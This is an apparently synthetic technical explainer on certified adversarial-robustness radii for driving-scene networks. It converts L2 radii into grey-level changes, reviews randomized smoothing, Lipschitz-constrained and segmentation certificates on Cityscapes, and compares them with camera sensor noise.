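# What certified perturbation radii mean on high-resolution driving images

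## What a certified radius is and how to read it in grey levels

A neural network that labels camera images can assign a different label when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) reviews a decade of work on the problem and lists the vulnerable driving tasks, including traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection and lane segmentation.

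Most early defences were empirical. Their designers trained a network to resist the attacks they knew and reported that those attacks now failed, but then someone would find a stronger one. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, recall that many of the defences accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018 were found to protect poorly soon after the acceptance notices. A robustness certificate is meant to end that cycle. It is a proof that a given network assigns the same label to a given image and to every image that differs from it by less than a certain amount, called the certified radius.

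Papers print the radius as a bare number, such as 0.5 or 8/255. Whether 0.5 is large depends on how the paper measures change, how many pixels the image has, and what scale the software uses for pixel values. A reader who gets one of these wrong can misjudge the radius by a factor of several hundred.

### A certificate on four pixel values

As an example, a two-by-two-pixel greyscale image has values of 100 and 110 in its top row and 110 and 120 in its bottom row. The values are on the usual 8-bit scale, which runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white) in steps called grey levels. A very simple network adds up each row and outputs which one is brighter. The sums are 210 and 230, so it outputs "bottom", with a margin of 20.

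Now someone raises the first value by 3 and lowers the third by 4. The L2 norm measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which here is √(9 + 16) = 5 grey levels. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, here 4. A norm ball is the set of all images within a given distance of the original under the chosen norm. In an L-infinity ball of radius 5, all four values may change by up to 5 at once. In an L2 ball, a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. With a radius of 10, one value may change by 10 if the others stay the same, or all four may change by 5.

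This network's true radius is easy to find by hand. The smallest change that erases the margin brightens both top pixels and darkens both bottom ones by 5 grey levels each, so that the rows tie at 220. The L-infinity radius is therefore 5. The same change has an L2 norm of √(4 × 25) = 10, and no change with a smaller L2 norm erases the margin, so the L2 radius is 10. The ratio between the two radii is √4, the square root of the number of pixel values, even though both describe the same change.

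For an image with d pixel values, the L2 norm of a perturbation can be as large as √d times its L-infinity norm. An L2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d, while an L-infinity certificate of radius ε guarantees an L2 radius of only ε. Both conversions are tight in the worst case, but a result certified in one norm can look very weak in the other.

A certified radius can be smaller than the true radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) requires a certificate to be sound, meaning that every image inside the ball keeps the label. It treats completeness, meaning that any larger ball contains an image that loses the label, as optional. On the toy image, a certificate of radius 3 would be sound but would fall short of the true radius by almost half. A small published radius may therefore mean that the network is fragile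 just outside it, or that the method could not prove more.

A certificate can be sound even when the label is wrong. If a network labels a road as a pavement, a valid certificate can guarantee that the wrong label will stay the same under small changes to the image. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, which counts only the answers that are both correct and provably stable.

### Three ways to obtain a radius

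**Bound propagation** replaces each pixel value with a range and pushes the ranges through the network layer by layer. If every value in the toy image may move by 4, the top row's sum lies between 202 and 218 and the bottom row's between 222 and 238. The ranges do not overlap, so no change of that size can alter the answer, and the method certifies an L-infinity radius of 4. It would also certify any other radius under 5. In a deep network, the ranges at each layer contain every value the activations can reach but usually also many they cannot, so the proof tends to fail even at some radii where the answer could not actually change. Jin and colleagues point out that some of these programs take a radius as input and either confirm it or fail to, so the user has to search for the largest value that passes. Large networks are also difficult to verify. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025),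 in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, note that even the best-known verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks (networks that label every pixel of an image) with fewer than a million parameters.

**Randomized smoothing** avoids looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run the network on many noisy copies, and let the copies vote. The winner of the vote is the answer of a new, smoothed network, and the certificate belongs to this smoothed network, not to the original. If the winning label takes a share p of the vote, the L2 radius is

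R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function: it turns a share into a number of standard deviations. A share of 0.5 gives 0, a share of 0.841 gives 1, and a share of 0.99 gives 2.33. With σ = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, a 99% vote certifies a radius of 0.58.

Shifting the image by a change δ shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. Some copies may then receive a different label, but the number that can is limited. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible network is one whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the shift. For that network, the share of copies that keep the original label falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the change. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The toy network has a flat boundary of this kind. With noise of 10 grey levels, the difference between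 its row sums has a standard deviation of 20, so the margin of 20 is one standard deviation and the correct vote is 0.841. The formula then gives 10 × 1 = 10 grey levels, which is the true radius.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image and used a lower confidence limit for p, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is too large. Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8σ, because the lower limit for p stays slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the method certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5 and for 12% at radius 3.0, and took 110 seconds per image. No other certified defence had worked on full-resolution ImageNet at that time.

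The same paper describes two limitations. An attacker who stays just inside the radius cannot change the true winner of the vote, but can make it so close that a practical implementation with fewer samples abstains from answering. The certified radius can also be much too small. The paper constructs a network whose smoothed version gives the same answer at every distance, but for which the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

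**Lipschitz-constrained networks** get their radius from a speed limit. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its output scores never move by more than L times the change in its input, both measured in the L2 norm. Suppose the winning label leads the runner-up by a margin M. To overturn it, the leading score has to come down and the other has to go up, and the cheapest way is for each to cover half the distance. That is a movement of M/√2 in the output, which takes a change of at least

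R = M / (√2 · L)

in the input. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this version of the bound. In the toy network the two scores are the row sums, L is √2, and the radius comes out as 20/2 = 10 grey levels once more. For a segmentation network Massena and colleagues apply the formula to each pixel's own margin.

L is hard to determine. Multiplying together a constant for each layer gives an upper bound, but in an ordinary network this bound is far larger than the true value. For a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times their estimate of the true constant, and the resulting radius was roughly 80 times smaller than the smallest harmful change that an attack could find. Later researchers, including Massena and colleagues, built each layer so that its constant cannot exceed 1. The product is then at most 1, and the certificate takes almost no computation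 beyond a single run of the network, though the constraint reduces accuracy somewhat.

All three proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Jin and colleagues exploited this rounding on a small network for handwritten digits. With a success rate of up to 15%, they found images that changed the network's label even though ordinary software measured their distance as inside the computed radius. Subtracting a small constant from the radius does not reliably prevent this. To avoid the problem, they carry guaranteed upper and lower limits through the whole calculation.

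### From a radius to grey levels

A colour image of H by W pixels has d = 3HW pixel values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue one. Put these on a scale from 0 to 1 and let the change have an L2 norm of R. The squared changes then add up to R², their average is R²/d, and the square root of the average is R/√d. Multiplying by 255 turns that into grey levels:

root-mean-square change = 255 · R / √d

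If the change is equally strong everywhere, this is simply how far each pixel value moves.

| Image size | Pixel values d | L2 radius 1.0 as a root-mean-square change | L2 norm of brightening every value by one grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 4.6 grey levels | 0.22 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.66 grey levels | 1.5 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 3,145,728 | 0.14 grey levels | 7.0 |
| 2048 × 1024 | 6,291,456 | 0.10 grey levels | 9.8 |

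A perturbation with a radius of 1.0 is faintly visible on a thumbnail, but when spread evenly over a driving image it changes each pixel value by a seventh of a grey level or less.

An attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixel values instead of spreading it evenly. If only m values change, all by the same amount, each can move by 255R/√m grey levels. For a radius of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues give figures of 255 grey levels for one pixel, 80 each for ten, 25 each for a hundred and 8 each for a thousand. Their "pixel" is a single channel value. A colour pixel has three, so the same radius lets one colour pixel change by 147 grey levels in each channel, and turning it from black to white requires a radius of 1.73.

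A radius looks smallest as a root-mean-square figure and largest as a single-pixel figure. Both figures describe the same ball, and the certificate must hold for both kinds of change and everything in between. The root-mean-square figure is better for comparison with changes that affect the whole picture, such as noise, fog and darkness. The formula with m is better for damage confined to a small area.

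An 8-bit image can only change in whole grey levels. An L2 radius of 1.0 covers a change of one grey level in about 65,000 pixel values (255² = 65,025), or 2% of the values in a 1024 by 1024 colour image, provided the rest stay unchanged. If the radius is below 1/255, or about 0.004, the ball contains no 8-bit image other than the original in either norm, so the certificate is trivially true. Tsuzuku and colleagues remark that earlier Lipschitz-based certificates were smaller than the usual discretization of images, even on small networks.

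Certified radii are small per pixel compared with the noise used in randomized smoothing. Noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves a pixel value by 64 grey levels, and the network mostly keeps its answer. This noise can certify a radius of 0.5, which is only a third of a grey level per pixel value when spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image. The radius is so much smaller because the noise is random, while the certificate must hold for the worst possible change within the radius.

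### What resizing does to a radius

Certificates in the table may seem weaker on larger images partly because of the units. Brightening a scene by one grey level looks the same at any resolution, but its L2 norm is 0.22 on the smallest image in the table and 9.8 on the largest, only because the larger image has more values to add up. Cohen and colleagues address the objection that a fixed radius is less impressive at 224 by 224 than at 56 by 56. They reply that a larger image tolerates more noise before its content disappears, so σ and the radius can both increase.

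Their argument can be made exact when an image is shrunk by replacing each block of k by k pixels with its average, which is a common method. Suppose a network has a certified L2 radius r on the small image. What is its certified radius on the large image if the averaging counts as the network's first step?

Each value in the small image changes by the average of the k² changes in its block of the large image. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the squared change in the small value is at most the sum of the squared changes in its block, divided by k². Summing over all blocks shows that averaging shrinks the L2 norm of the change by a factor of at least k. A change to the large image must therefore have a norm of at least kr to produce a change of norm r in the small one, so the radius on the large image is at least kr. Cohen and colleagues prove the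 case k = 2 for randomized smoothing, where the radius doubles.

The toy image shows why the rule includes "at least". Taken as a single block, its four values average 110. Raising all four by 1 has an L2 norm of 2 and moves the average by 1, the most that any change with this norm can move it. Raising one value by 2 has the same norm but moves the average by only 0.5. Raising two values by 20 and lowering the other two by 20 has a norm of 40 and leaves the average unchanged.

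Averaging leaves the certified L-infinity radius unchanged, because if no value moves by more than ε, no average does either. The root-mean-square figure for the L2 radius also stays the same, because kr divided by the square root of k²d is r/√d. For example, a network with an L2 radius of 0.25 at 256 by 256 has a radius of at least 1.0 on 1024 by 1024 images if 4 by 4 averaging first reduces them to 256 by 256. The network is the same and only the input size has changed, so a radius of 0.25 at the smaller size and 1.0 at the larger size both come to a root-mean-square change of 0.14 grey levels.

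Raw L2 radii from images of different sizes are therefore a poor basis for comparison. To allow the same grey-level change per pixel, the L2 radius has to grow in proportion to the side of the image. A radius of 0.5 is thus a much easier target on full camera frames than on small photographs. If the certified radius falls in grey levels as well as in L2, either the model is less robust or the proof is looser.

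The averaging that enlarges the radius also removes fine detail, and a distant pedestrian may be only a few pixels wide. The larger radius depends on the resizing method. Shrinking an image by keeping one pixel from each block does not enlarge the radius, because an attacker can put the whole change into the pixels that are kept.

### Checking the pixel scale

The conversion to grey levels assumes that black is 0 and white is 1. Massena and colleagues use this scale, so their radii of 0.1 and 0.17 for street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset convert directly. Some software keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. On that scale, an L2 radius of 0.5 is half a grey level in one pixel value, which is smaller than any change an 8-bit image can store. On the 0 to 1 scale, the same radius is 127.5 grey levels in one pixel value. Cohen and colleagues write it as 127/255, which readers could mistake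 for a change of 127 grey levels across the whole picture.

Normalisation is harder to spot. Most image networks subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, which for ImageNet is about 0.225. A radius measured after this step is more than four times as large as it would be in the original units. Cohen and colleagues add their noise before normalising so that their radii refer to the original image. When they compare their method with earlier ones, they use the earlier papers' preprocessing, and they warn that the resulting radii on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images, are not comparable with the others in their paper. The standard deviation differs slightly between channels, so a safe conversion multiplies the normalised radius by the smallest one, which is 0.224 for ImageNet. A normalised L2 radius of 0.5 then becomes 0.112, or about 29 grey levels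 in a single pixel value. In a Lipschitz-constrained network, dividing by 0.225 amounts to an extra layer with a constant of about 4.4, and L must include this factor for the radius to refer to the camera image.

### Two meanings of "certified"

Before this work, the car industry used "certified" to mean that a public authority or an accredited body had examined a vehicle, or part of one, against written rules and confirmed that it complied. The resulting approval applies to a product, and someone is answerable for it.

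A certified radius is computed by a program for one network on one image, and it bounds how much a particular family of changes to the image can affect the output. Computing it involves no authority and no examination of a product, so a network could have a large certified radius on every image in a dataset without being approved to steer anything. An approved driving system may also contain networks for which nobody has ever computed a radius. When Yan and Yin write of a "certified radius" in a survey of automated driving, they use the term in the sense of the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

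## Street-scene segmentation certified in the L2 norm

Cityscapes is a collection of street photographs from 50 cities in Germany and nearby countries. Each image is 1024 by 2048 pixels. In the standard test, a network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person, which gives 2,097,152 labels per image. An ordinary certificate covers one label, so researchers first had to find a way to certify about two million together.

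### One vote per pixel

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) presented the first certificates for large segmentation networks on images of this size. Its method, SegCertify, applies randomized smoothing to every pixel by taking a vote over noisy copies of the image.

They found that two simple extensions fail. The first treats the complete label map as a single answer. Noise nearly always changes the label of some pixel, so hardly any two noisy copies produce the same map, and no map gets a majority. The second votes on each pixel separately and gives the image the smallest radius of any pixel. A single unstable pixel, perhaps on the edge between a car and the road, can then reduce the image's radius to almost zero. Errors also add up. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, two million of them may include about 2,000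 false ones.

In SegCertify, the user fixes the radius in advance by choosing a threshold τ, the share of the vote that a label must exceed. It takes the place of the measured share p in the smoothing formula:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.17. The smoothed network labels a pixel only if a statistical test shows that the leading label would appear in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise it abstains, leaving the pixel unlabelled. All labelled pixels share the same radius, and abstaining on unstable pixels does not affect them.

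The test uses 10 noisy copies to guess each pixel's leading label and 100 fresh copies to count how often that label appears. A high count could be luck, so the program computes how likely such a count would be if the label's true share were only 75%. The chance of even one false certificate in the image must stay below 0.1%. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide 0.001 by the number of pixels, which gives a limit of about 5 in 10 billion for each pixel. A pixel then needs at least 98 of the 100 votes. SegCertify uses a slightly more lenient rule, the Holm correction, which relaxes the limit as more pixels pass. Once about four-fifths of the pixels have at least 98 votes, 97 are enough for the others. A pixel therefore needs about 97% of the votes to pass a nominal threshold of 75%. The 0.1% limit applies to each image separately, so a run of 1,000 images may still include one with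 a false certificate.

Fischer and colleagues trained HRNet, a segmentation network, on images with noise of σ = 0.25 and tested it on 100 Cityscapes images. At full image size and a radius of 0.17, the certified pixel accuracy was 88%, and the smoothed network abstained on 11% of pixels. Each image took 93 seconds on one graphics card. The same network without smoothing labelled 91% of pixels correctly, and an HRNet with ordinary training labelled 97% correctly.

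Pixel accuracy misses much of the loss because small objects contribute few pixels. Intersection over union (IoU) is a stricter measure. It divides the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap by the total area the two cover together. Mean IoU across classes fell from 0.81 to 0.57 when the network trained on noise. Abstentions are also uneven. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) ran the same network on 200 Cityscapes images at the same radius. The network abstained on 7% of all pixels, but on 21% with every class weighted equally. On the first 100 images, it abstained on 19% of the pixels at object boundaries and on 5% elsewhere.

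### Noise first, then shrinking

SegCertify's best results at large radii come from running HRNet on a shrunken image and enlarging the label map afterwards. These radii apply to the full camera image if the noise is added before shrinking, and to the smaller image if it is added after. In the second case, if the image is shrunk by averaging blocks of pixels, the equivalent radius on the full image is larger.

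Fischer and colleagues do not say outright whether they add the noise before or after shrinking the image, but the evidence suggests before. They define the radius on the input image, certify the full-size label map in every case, and remark that shrinking "acts as a natural denoising step", which it can only do if the noise is already there. Their results also fit this order. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 34% at full size but 86% at half size. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise from 0.5 to 0.25, the level on which they had trained the network. Noise added after shrinking would still have been at 0.5.

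The largest radius in their Cityscapes results is 0.82, which they obtained with σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95 and 500 noisy copies. On half-size images, certified accuracy was 82%, the method abstained on 16% of pixels, and each image took 229 seconds.

### Why more noise costs accuracy

The formula for R allows two ways of enlarging the radius. One is to increase σ, since doubling σ doubles R if the leading label keeps its share of the vote. At σ = 0.5, however, the noise typically moves a pixel value by 128 grey levels, half the range from black to white. The network can still recognise a large area such as the road, because thousands of pixels carry the same information. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels, and strong noise can hide the outline. The network then labels the noisy copies differently, and the leading label's share falls below the threshold.

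Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* that extra noise can weaken a certificate if the top class's share of the vote falls far enough. For example, if σ doubles for a pixel whose top class had 99% of the vote, that share must stay above about 88% for the radius to grow.

At full image size, Fischer and colleagues found that raising σ from 0.25 to 0.33 and then 0.5 increased the certified radius from 0.17 to 0.22 and then 0.34. Certified accuracy fell from 88% to 78% and then 34%, while abstentions rose from 11% to 20% and then 40%. At σ = 0.5, correct labels and abstentions together cover 74% of the image, so roughly a quarter of the pixels received a wrong label that the method certified as stable. Some of the decline in accuracy comes from testing with more noise than the network was trained on.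 Training with more noise would reduce this mismatch but lower accuracy on clean images.

Raising τ reduces accuracy less but takes more time. At half size and σ = 0.25, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 increased the radius from 0.17 to 0.41, while certified accuracy fell only from 88% to 86%. The time per image tripled from 76 to 229 seconds. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote could not establish a share above 95%, because a label with a true share of exactly 95% wins all 100 copies about 0.6% of the time, which is far too often for a test on two million pixels. With 500 copies, the test can succeed, but only if all but one or two agree. A threshold of 0.99 yields a radius only 1.4 times that at 0.95. For that threshold, Fischer and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image, and only on a different dataset with smaller photographs.

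### Denoising, local noise and coarser labels

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model to try to remove the noise before segmentation. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images step by step, and it can also clean up a noisy image. With the noise-trained HRNet at full size, this raised certified accuracy from 34% to 55% at radius 0.34 and from 6% to 36% at radius 0.67, but lowered it from 88% to 70% at radius 0.17. A larger segmentation network trained only on clean images did better, with 77%, 65% and 47% at radii 0.17, 0.34 and 0.67.

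Laousy and colleagues report an average gain of 21 percentage points over earlier methods on two datasets, but their main comparison uses full-size images, where noise hurts SegCertify most. Two years earlier, SegCertify had certified 86% of pixels at radius 0.34 and 83% at 0.64 by running the network on half-size images. On Cityscapes, shrinking the image therefore worked better than denoising it and took less computation. Denoising has the advantage of working with existing networks that were not trained on noise.

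The denoiser explains part of the shortfall. It accepts only 256-by-256-pixel images, so each of its pixels represents 32 pixels of a Cityscapes image. It can also change the scene. When Laousy and colleagues ran it in many small steps instead of one, certified accuracy at radius 0.67 dropped from 47% to 29%. In one example from the other dataset, a flower pot and a person reading disappeared.

Schuchardt and colleagues kept the noise but distributed it unevenly. They divided the image into a grid and, to label one cell, added little noise there and more to distant cells. This preserves accuracy if a pixel's label depends mainly on its surroundings. It also makes an attack harder, because a single altered image has to change all the labels at once, and a change that affects the labels in one corner may do little in another. The attacker has to divide a limited perturbation budget across the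 image, and an optimisation program calculates how many labels the best division could change. On everyday photographs at half size, this calculation extended the largest certifiable radius from 0.45 to 1.15.

The method required considerable computation because every cell needs its own noisy copies. A grid of three by five cells takes 15 times as many. When Schuchardt and colleagues allowed SegCertify the same total number of copies, it matched or beat their method over most of the range. For Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues cite 153,600 copies and 1,204 seconds (about 20 minutes) per image.

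Anani and colleagues reduced abstentions at the same radius by making the labels less specific. If some noisy copies of a pixel are classified as car and others as truck, neither label may have a large enough majority to certify, but "vehicle" may easily have one. Their program uses the first 10 copies to find pixels whose top two classes are nearly tied, gives those pixels a coarser label, and tests that label on fresh copies. On full-size Cityscapes images, abstentions fell from 26% to 15% at radius 0.34 and from 39% to 28% at radius 0.82.

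A coarser label contains less information, so Anani and colleagues also devised a score that gives it less weight. A label that covers two of the 19 classes counts as 1 − log 2 / log 19 = 0.76 of an exact one. On this score the gains are much smaller, from 0.41 to 0.44 at radius 0.34 and from 0.36 to 0.40 at radius 0.82. They argue that knowing whether an area is drivable is still better than having no label, which seems right for braking, but a planner that has to predict how an obstacle will move needs more detail.

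### A certificate in a tenth of a second

Massena and colleagues use a Lipschitz-constrained network instead of noise. On Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, it reached 81.80% certified pixel accuracy at radius 0.1 and 77.34% at radius 0.17. Labelling and certifying an image took about 0.1 seconds in total. For comparison, they ran SegCertify on an unconstrained network of the same type and got 83.13% and 84.84% on 100 images, taking about a minute per image. They counted abstentions as errors.

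A pixel certified at radius 0.17 is also certified at 0.1, so the settings that gave SegCertify 84.84% at the larger radius would give at least that much at the smaller one. Its reported result is lower at 0.1, but that run used 80 noisy copies, compared with 120 at 0.17. With only 60 copies, the results dropped to 53% and 39%.

The statistical test explains much of this drop at radius 0.17. An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has about a million labels, so the test for each pixel has to meet a limit of about 1 in a billion. With σ = 0.3, even a unanimous vote of 60 copies has a probability of 1.7 in a billion under the hypothesis the test must reject, so no pixel can pass. Pixels can pass at σ = 0.4, the next noise level Massena and colleagues tried, but the extra noise lowers accuracy.

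SegCertify's small lead at 80 and 120 copies could come from a tighter proof or from a more accurate network. To separate these explanations, Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz-constrained network, using pet photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 copies per image to beat the Lipschitz bound, which suggests that its lead on Cityscapes came mainly from the more accurate network. A constrained network that they trained for accuracy labelled 92.07% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, against 94.41% without the constraint. That network was too brittle to certify at useful radii, so for the certified results they changed the training to give up some accuracy for wider margins.

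The percentages from the two methods also have different meanings. SegCertify identifies particular pixels and guarantees each one. Massena and colleagues calculate how many pixels an attacker could change at once. For each correct pixel, they take the radius r that follows from its own margin. Overturning several pixels in one image requires a change ε that satisfies

r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + … ≤ ε²

The program sorts the pixels from weakest to strongest and adds up their squared radii until the total reaches the square of the attacker's budget. If every pixel in a 1024 by 1024 image has a radius of 0.001, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could change the predictions for at most 0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000 pixels, or about 1% of the image. The certified accuracy at radius 0.1 would be about 99%, although no individual pixel is certified at that radius.

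An attacker could concentrate the entire perturbation on one pedestrian. Massena and colleagues calculated the guaranteed IoU for the class "person", allowing the attacker both to erase real people and to create false ones. It falls from 47.37% without an attack to 31.76% at radius 0.01, 11.43% at 0.05 and 3.83% at 0.1, although 81.80% of all pixels are certified at radius 0.1. An attacker limited to radius 0.01 can change only six pixel values by one grey level each.

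These figures are lower limits on performance, and real attacks may not reduce it that far. The calculation assumes that an attacker can produce any change in the output within the Lipschitz limit, although many such changes may not correspond to any possible image. On the pet photographs, actual attacks did less damage than the bound allows, and the gap widened as the radius grew. The network's score for people under attack may therefore be much higher than 3.83%, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

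### The radii next to 8-bit rounding

All these radii use a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Over the 3,145,728 pixel values of a 1024 by 1024 colour image, a radius of 0.17 amounts to a root-mean-square change of

255 × 0.17 / √3,145,728 = 43.35 / 1,773.6 = 0.024 grey levels

A full Cityscapes image has twice as many values, so the same radius comes to 0.017 grey levels. The figures in the table hold if the noise is added to the full-size image before denoising, as in SegCertify.

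| Certificate on Cityscapes | L2 radius | Root-mean-square change in grey levels | Certified pixel accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, full size, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 88% | 11% |
| SegCertify, full size, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.035 | 34% | 40% |
| SegCertify, half size, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.035 | 86% | 10% |
| SegCertify, half size, σ = 0.5, 500 copies | 0.82 | 0.083 | 82% | 16% |
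| Denoising with the larger network | 0.34 | 0.035 | 65% | 36% |
| Denoising with the larger network | 0.67 | 0.068 | 47% | 53% |
| Lipschitz-constrained network | 0.10 | 0.014 | 82% | none |
| Lipschitz-constrained network | 0.17 | 0.024 | 77% | none |

Massena and colleagues do not say how they made square images from frames twice as wide as they are high. If they cropped the frames, the certificate covers half of the camera's view. If they averaged neighbouring columns, the radius of 0.17 corresponds to at least 0.24 on the original frame.

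For scale, a camera that stores 8-bit images rounds every pixel value to a whole grey level. If all fractions are equally likely, the rounding error lies anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 and has a root-mean-square size of 1/√12 = 0.289 grey levels. Over the whole 1024 by 1024 image, its L2 norm is

(0.289 / 255) × 1,773.6 = 2.0

This is twelve times the radius of 0.17 and twenty times the radius of 0.1. On a full-size image the rounding error has a norm of 2.8, more than three times SegCertify's largest radius. The certificate is centred on the stored image, so the unrounded version lies well outside the certified ball. If one program rounds to the nearest level and another always rounds down, their images differ by one grey level in about half of all values, which gives an L2 distance of 4.9, or 29 times the radius of 0.17.

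This does not make rounding dangerous. Rounding errors are not chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses, and SegCertify's votes show that segmentation networks can tolerate much stronger random noise. But the certificate does not justify trusting the network with a rounded image.

The best argument for such small radii is that attacks of this size succeed. Fischer and colleagues altered a Cityscapes image by an L2 norm of 0.16, or 0.016 grey levels root-mean-square, and an undefended network then produced a label map very different from the true one. SegCertify's radius of 0.17 rules out that attack for every pixel it labels. However, the attack used fractional pixel values, without rounding them to whole grey levels. In an 8-bit image, a norm of 0.16 allows changes to at most 1,664 of the 6.3 million values, by one grey level each. Fischer and colleagues did not test whether an attack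 can succeed under that restriction.

These radii also allow only small changes when the change is concentrated in a few pixels. On the 1024 by 1024 images, a radius of 0.17 allows a change of one grey level in 1,879 pixel values, or of 25 grey levels in each channel of a single colour pixel. Even the largest radius in the table is less than half of the 1.73 needed to turn one colour pixel from black to white.

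## Sensor noise of a driving camera against the certified radius

Rounding to whole grey levels is one of the smaller errors in a camera image. Before rounding, the sensor adds noise that changes from frame to frame, so a network in a parked car receives slightly different images of an unchanging street. Ideally, a robustness certificate would prove that these differences cannot change the network's output.

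### From photons to grey levels

EMVA 1288 is the European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring camera noise. In its linear camera model (EMVA, 2021), light frees electrons in a pixel during the exposure, and the camera amplifies their charge and converts it into a whole number.

Photons arrive at random, which causes shot noise. The number of electrons follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 5,000 electrons on average therefore varies by about √5,000 = 71 electrons from frame to frame, and no improvement to the camera can remove this variation. The electronics add read noise, which does not depend on the light. Heat also frees electrons, adding noise that grows with exposure time and temperature. EMVA groups this thermal noise and read noise together as "dark noise". Quantization rounds the signal to whole gray levels, which adds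 an error with a variance of 1/12.

The variances add up. If N is the mean number of electrons from light, σ_d the dark noise in electrons and K the number of grey levels per electron, the noise in grey levels has a variance of

K² · (N + σ_d²) + 1/12

Teledyne Vision Solutions' *EMVA 1288 Overview* gives an idea of real noise levels, though for industrial cameras rather than car cameras. At saturation, the brightest level a sensor can record, the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 35 decibels (a ratio of 56) for every sensor in one of the company's product ranges and 40 decibels (a ratio of 100) for the best. Noise at saturation is mostly shot noise, so the ratio is roughly the square root of the number of electrons collected, which gives about 3,200 and 10,000 electrons. If the camera stores saturation as white, the noise there is at most 4.5 grey levels, or 2.5 for the best sensors. At half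 that brightness, it is at most 3.2 or 1.8. A car camera with smaller pixels would collect fewer electrons and have more noise.

The table gives two examples for a uniformly lit image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The electron counts are assumed round numbers, not measurements of a car camera. White corresponds to 10,000 electrons by day. At night, the camera multiplies its gain by 16.

| | Bright | Dark |
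|---|---|---|
| Mean electrons per pixel value | 5,000 | 100 |
| Shot noise | 70.7 electrons | 10 electrons |
| Dark noise | 5 electrons | 5 electrons |
| Shot and dark noise combined | 70.9 electrons | 11.2 electrons |
| Grey levels per electron | 0.0255 | 0.408 |
| Mean brightness | 127.5 grey levels | 40.8 grey levels |
| Noise including rounding | 1.8 grey levels | 4.6 grey levels |
| L2 norm of the noise | 12.7 | 31.8 |
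| Multiple of a radius of 0.17 | 75 | 187 |

The dark image has less noise in electrons but more in grey levels, because the camera amplifies the noise along with the signal. Leaving the gain at its daytime setting would not help much, because the mean brightness would be only 2.5 grey levels and rounding would add noise equivalent to 11 electrons, more than twice the dark noise.

### How the camera's processing changes the noise

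The L2 norms in the table assume independent noise in each of the three million pixel values. Most colour sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. If the camera simply averages those neighbours, the filled-in values have less noise than the measured ones, and the L2 norm of the noise over the whole image falls by about 24%, from 12.7 to 9.7 in the bright example. But neighbouring values then share some of their noise, so they tend to be too high or too low together.

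Denoising by averaging each value with its eight neighbours reduces independent noise to a third, but it turns fine grain into soft blotches. Some cameras also average successive frames, which makes an error in one frame more likely to persist into the next.

Tone mapping brightens the shadows and compresses the highlights, and it multiplies the noise at each brightness by the slope of the tone curve. With a common curve, which raises brightness to the power of 1/2.2, the noise falls from 1.8 to 1.2 grey levels in the bright example and rises from 4.6 to 5.6 in the dark one. JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding removes much of the fine noise and adds an error spread across the block.

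EMVA's linear model assumes that noise is independent between pixels and from one frame to the next. According to the standard, debayering, denoising and edge sharpening break this assumption. The model therefore describes raw sensor data, while the network usually receives a processed image.

### Noise lies far outside the certified ball

Noise of 2 grey levels is a reasonable round figure for a good camera by day. On a 1024 by 1024 colour image its L2 norm is

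(2 / 255) × 1,773.6 = 13.9

The norm of the sensor noise is about 80 times the radius of 0.17 certified for street scenes. Because each frame has so many pixel values, the norm varies little between frames, with a standard deviation of about 0.006, so no frame will fall within the certified radius by chance.

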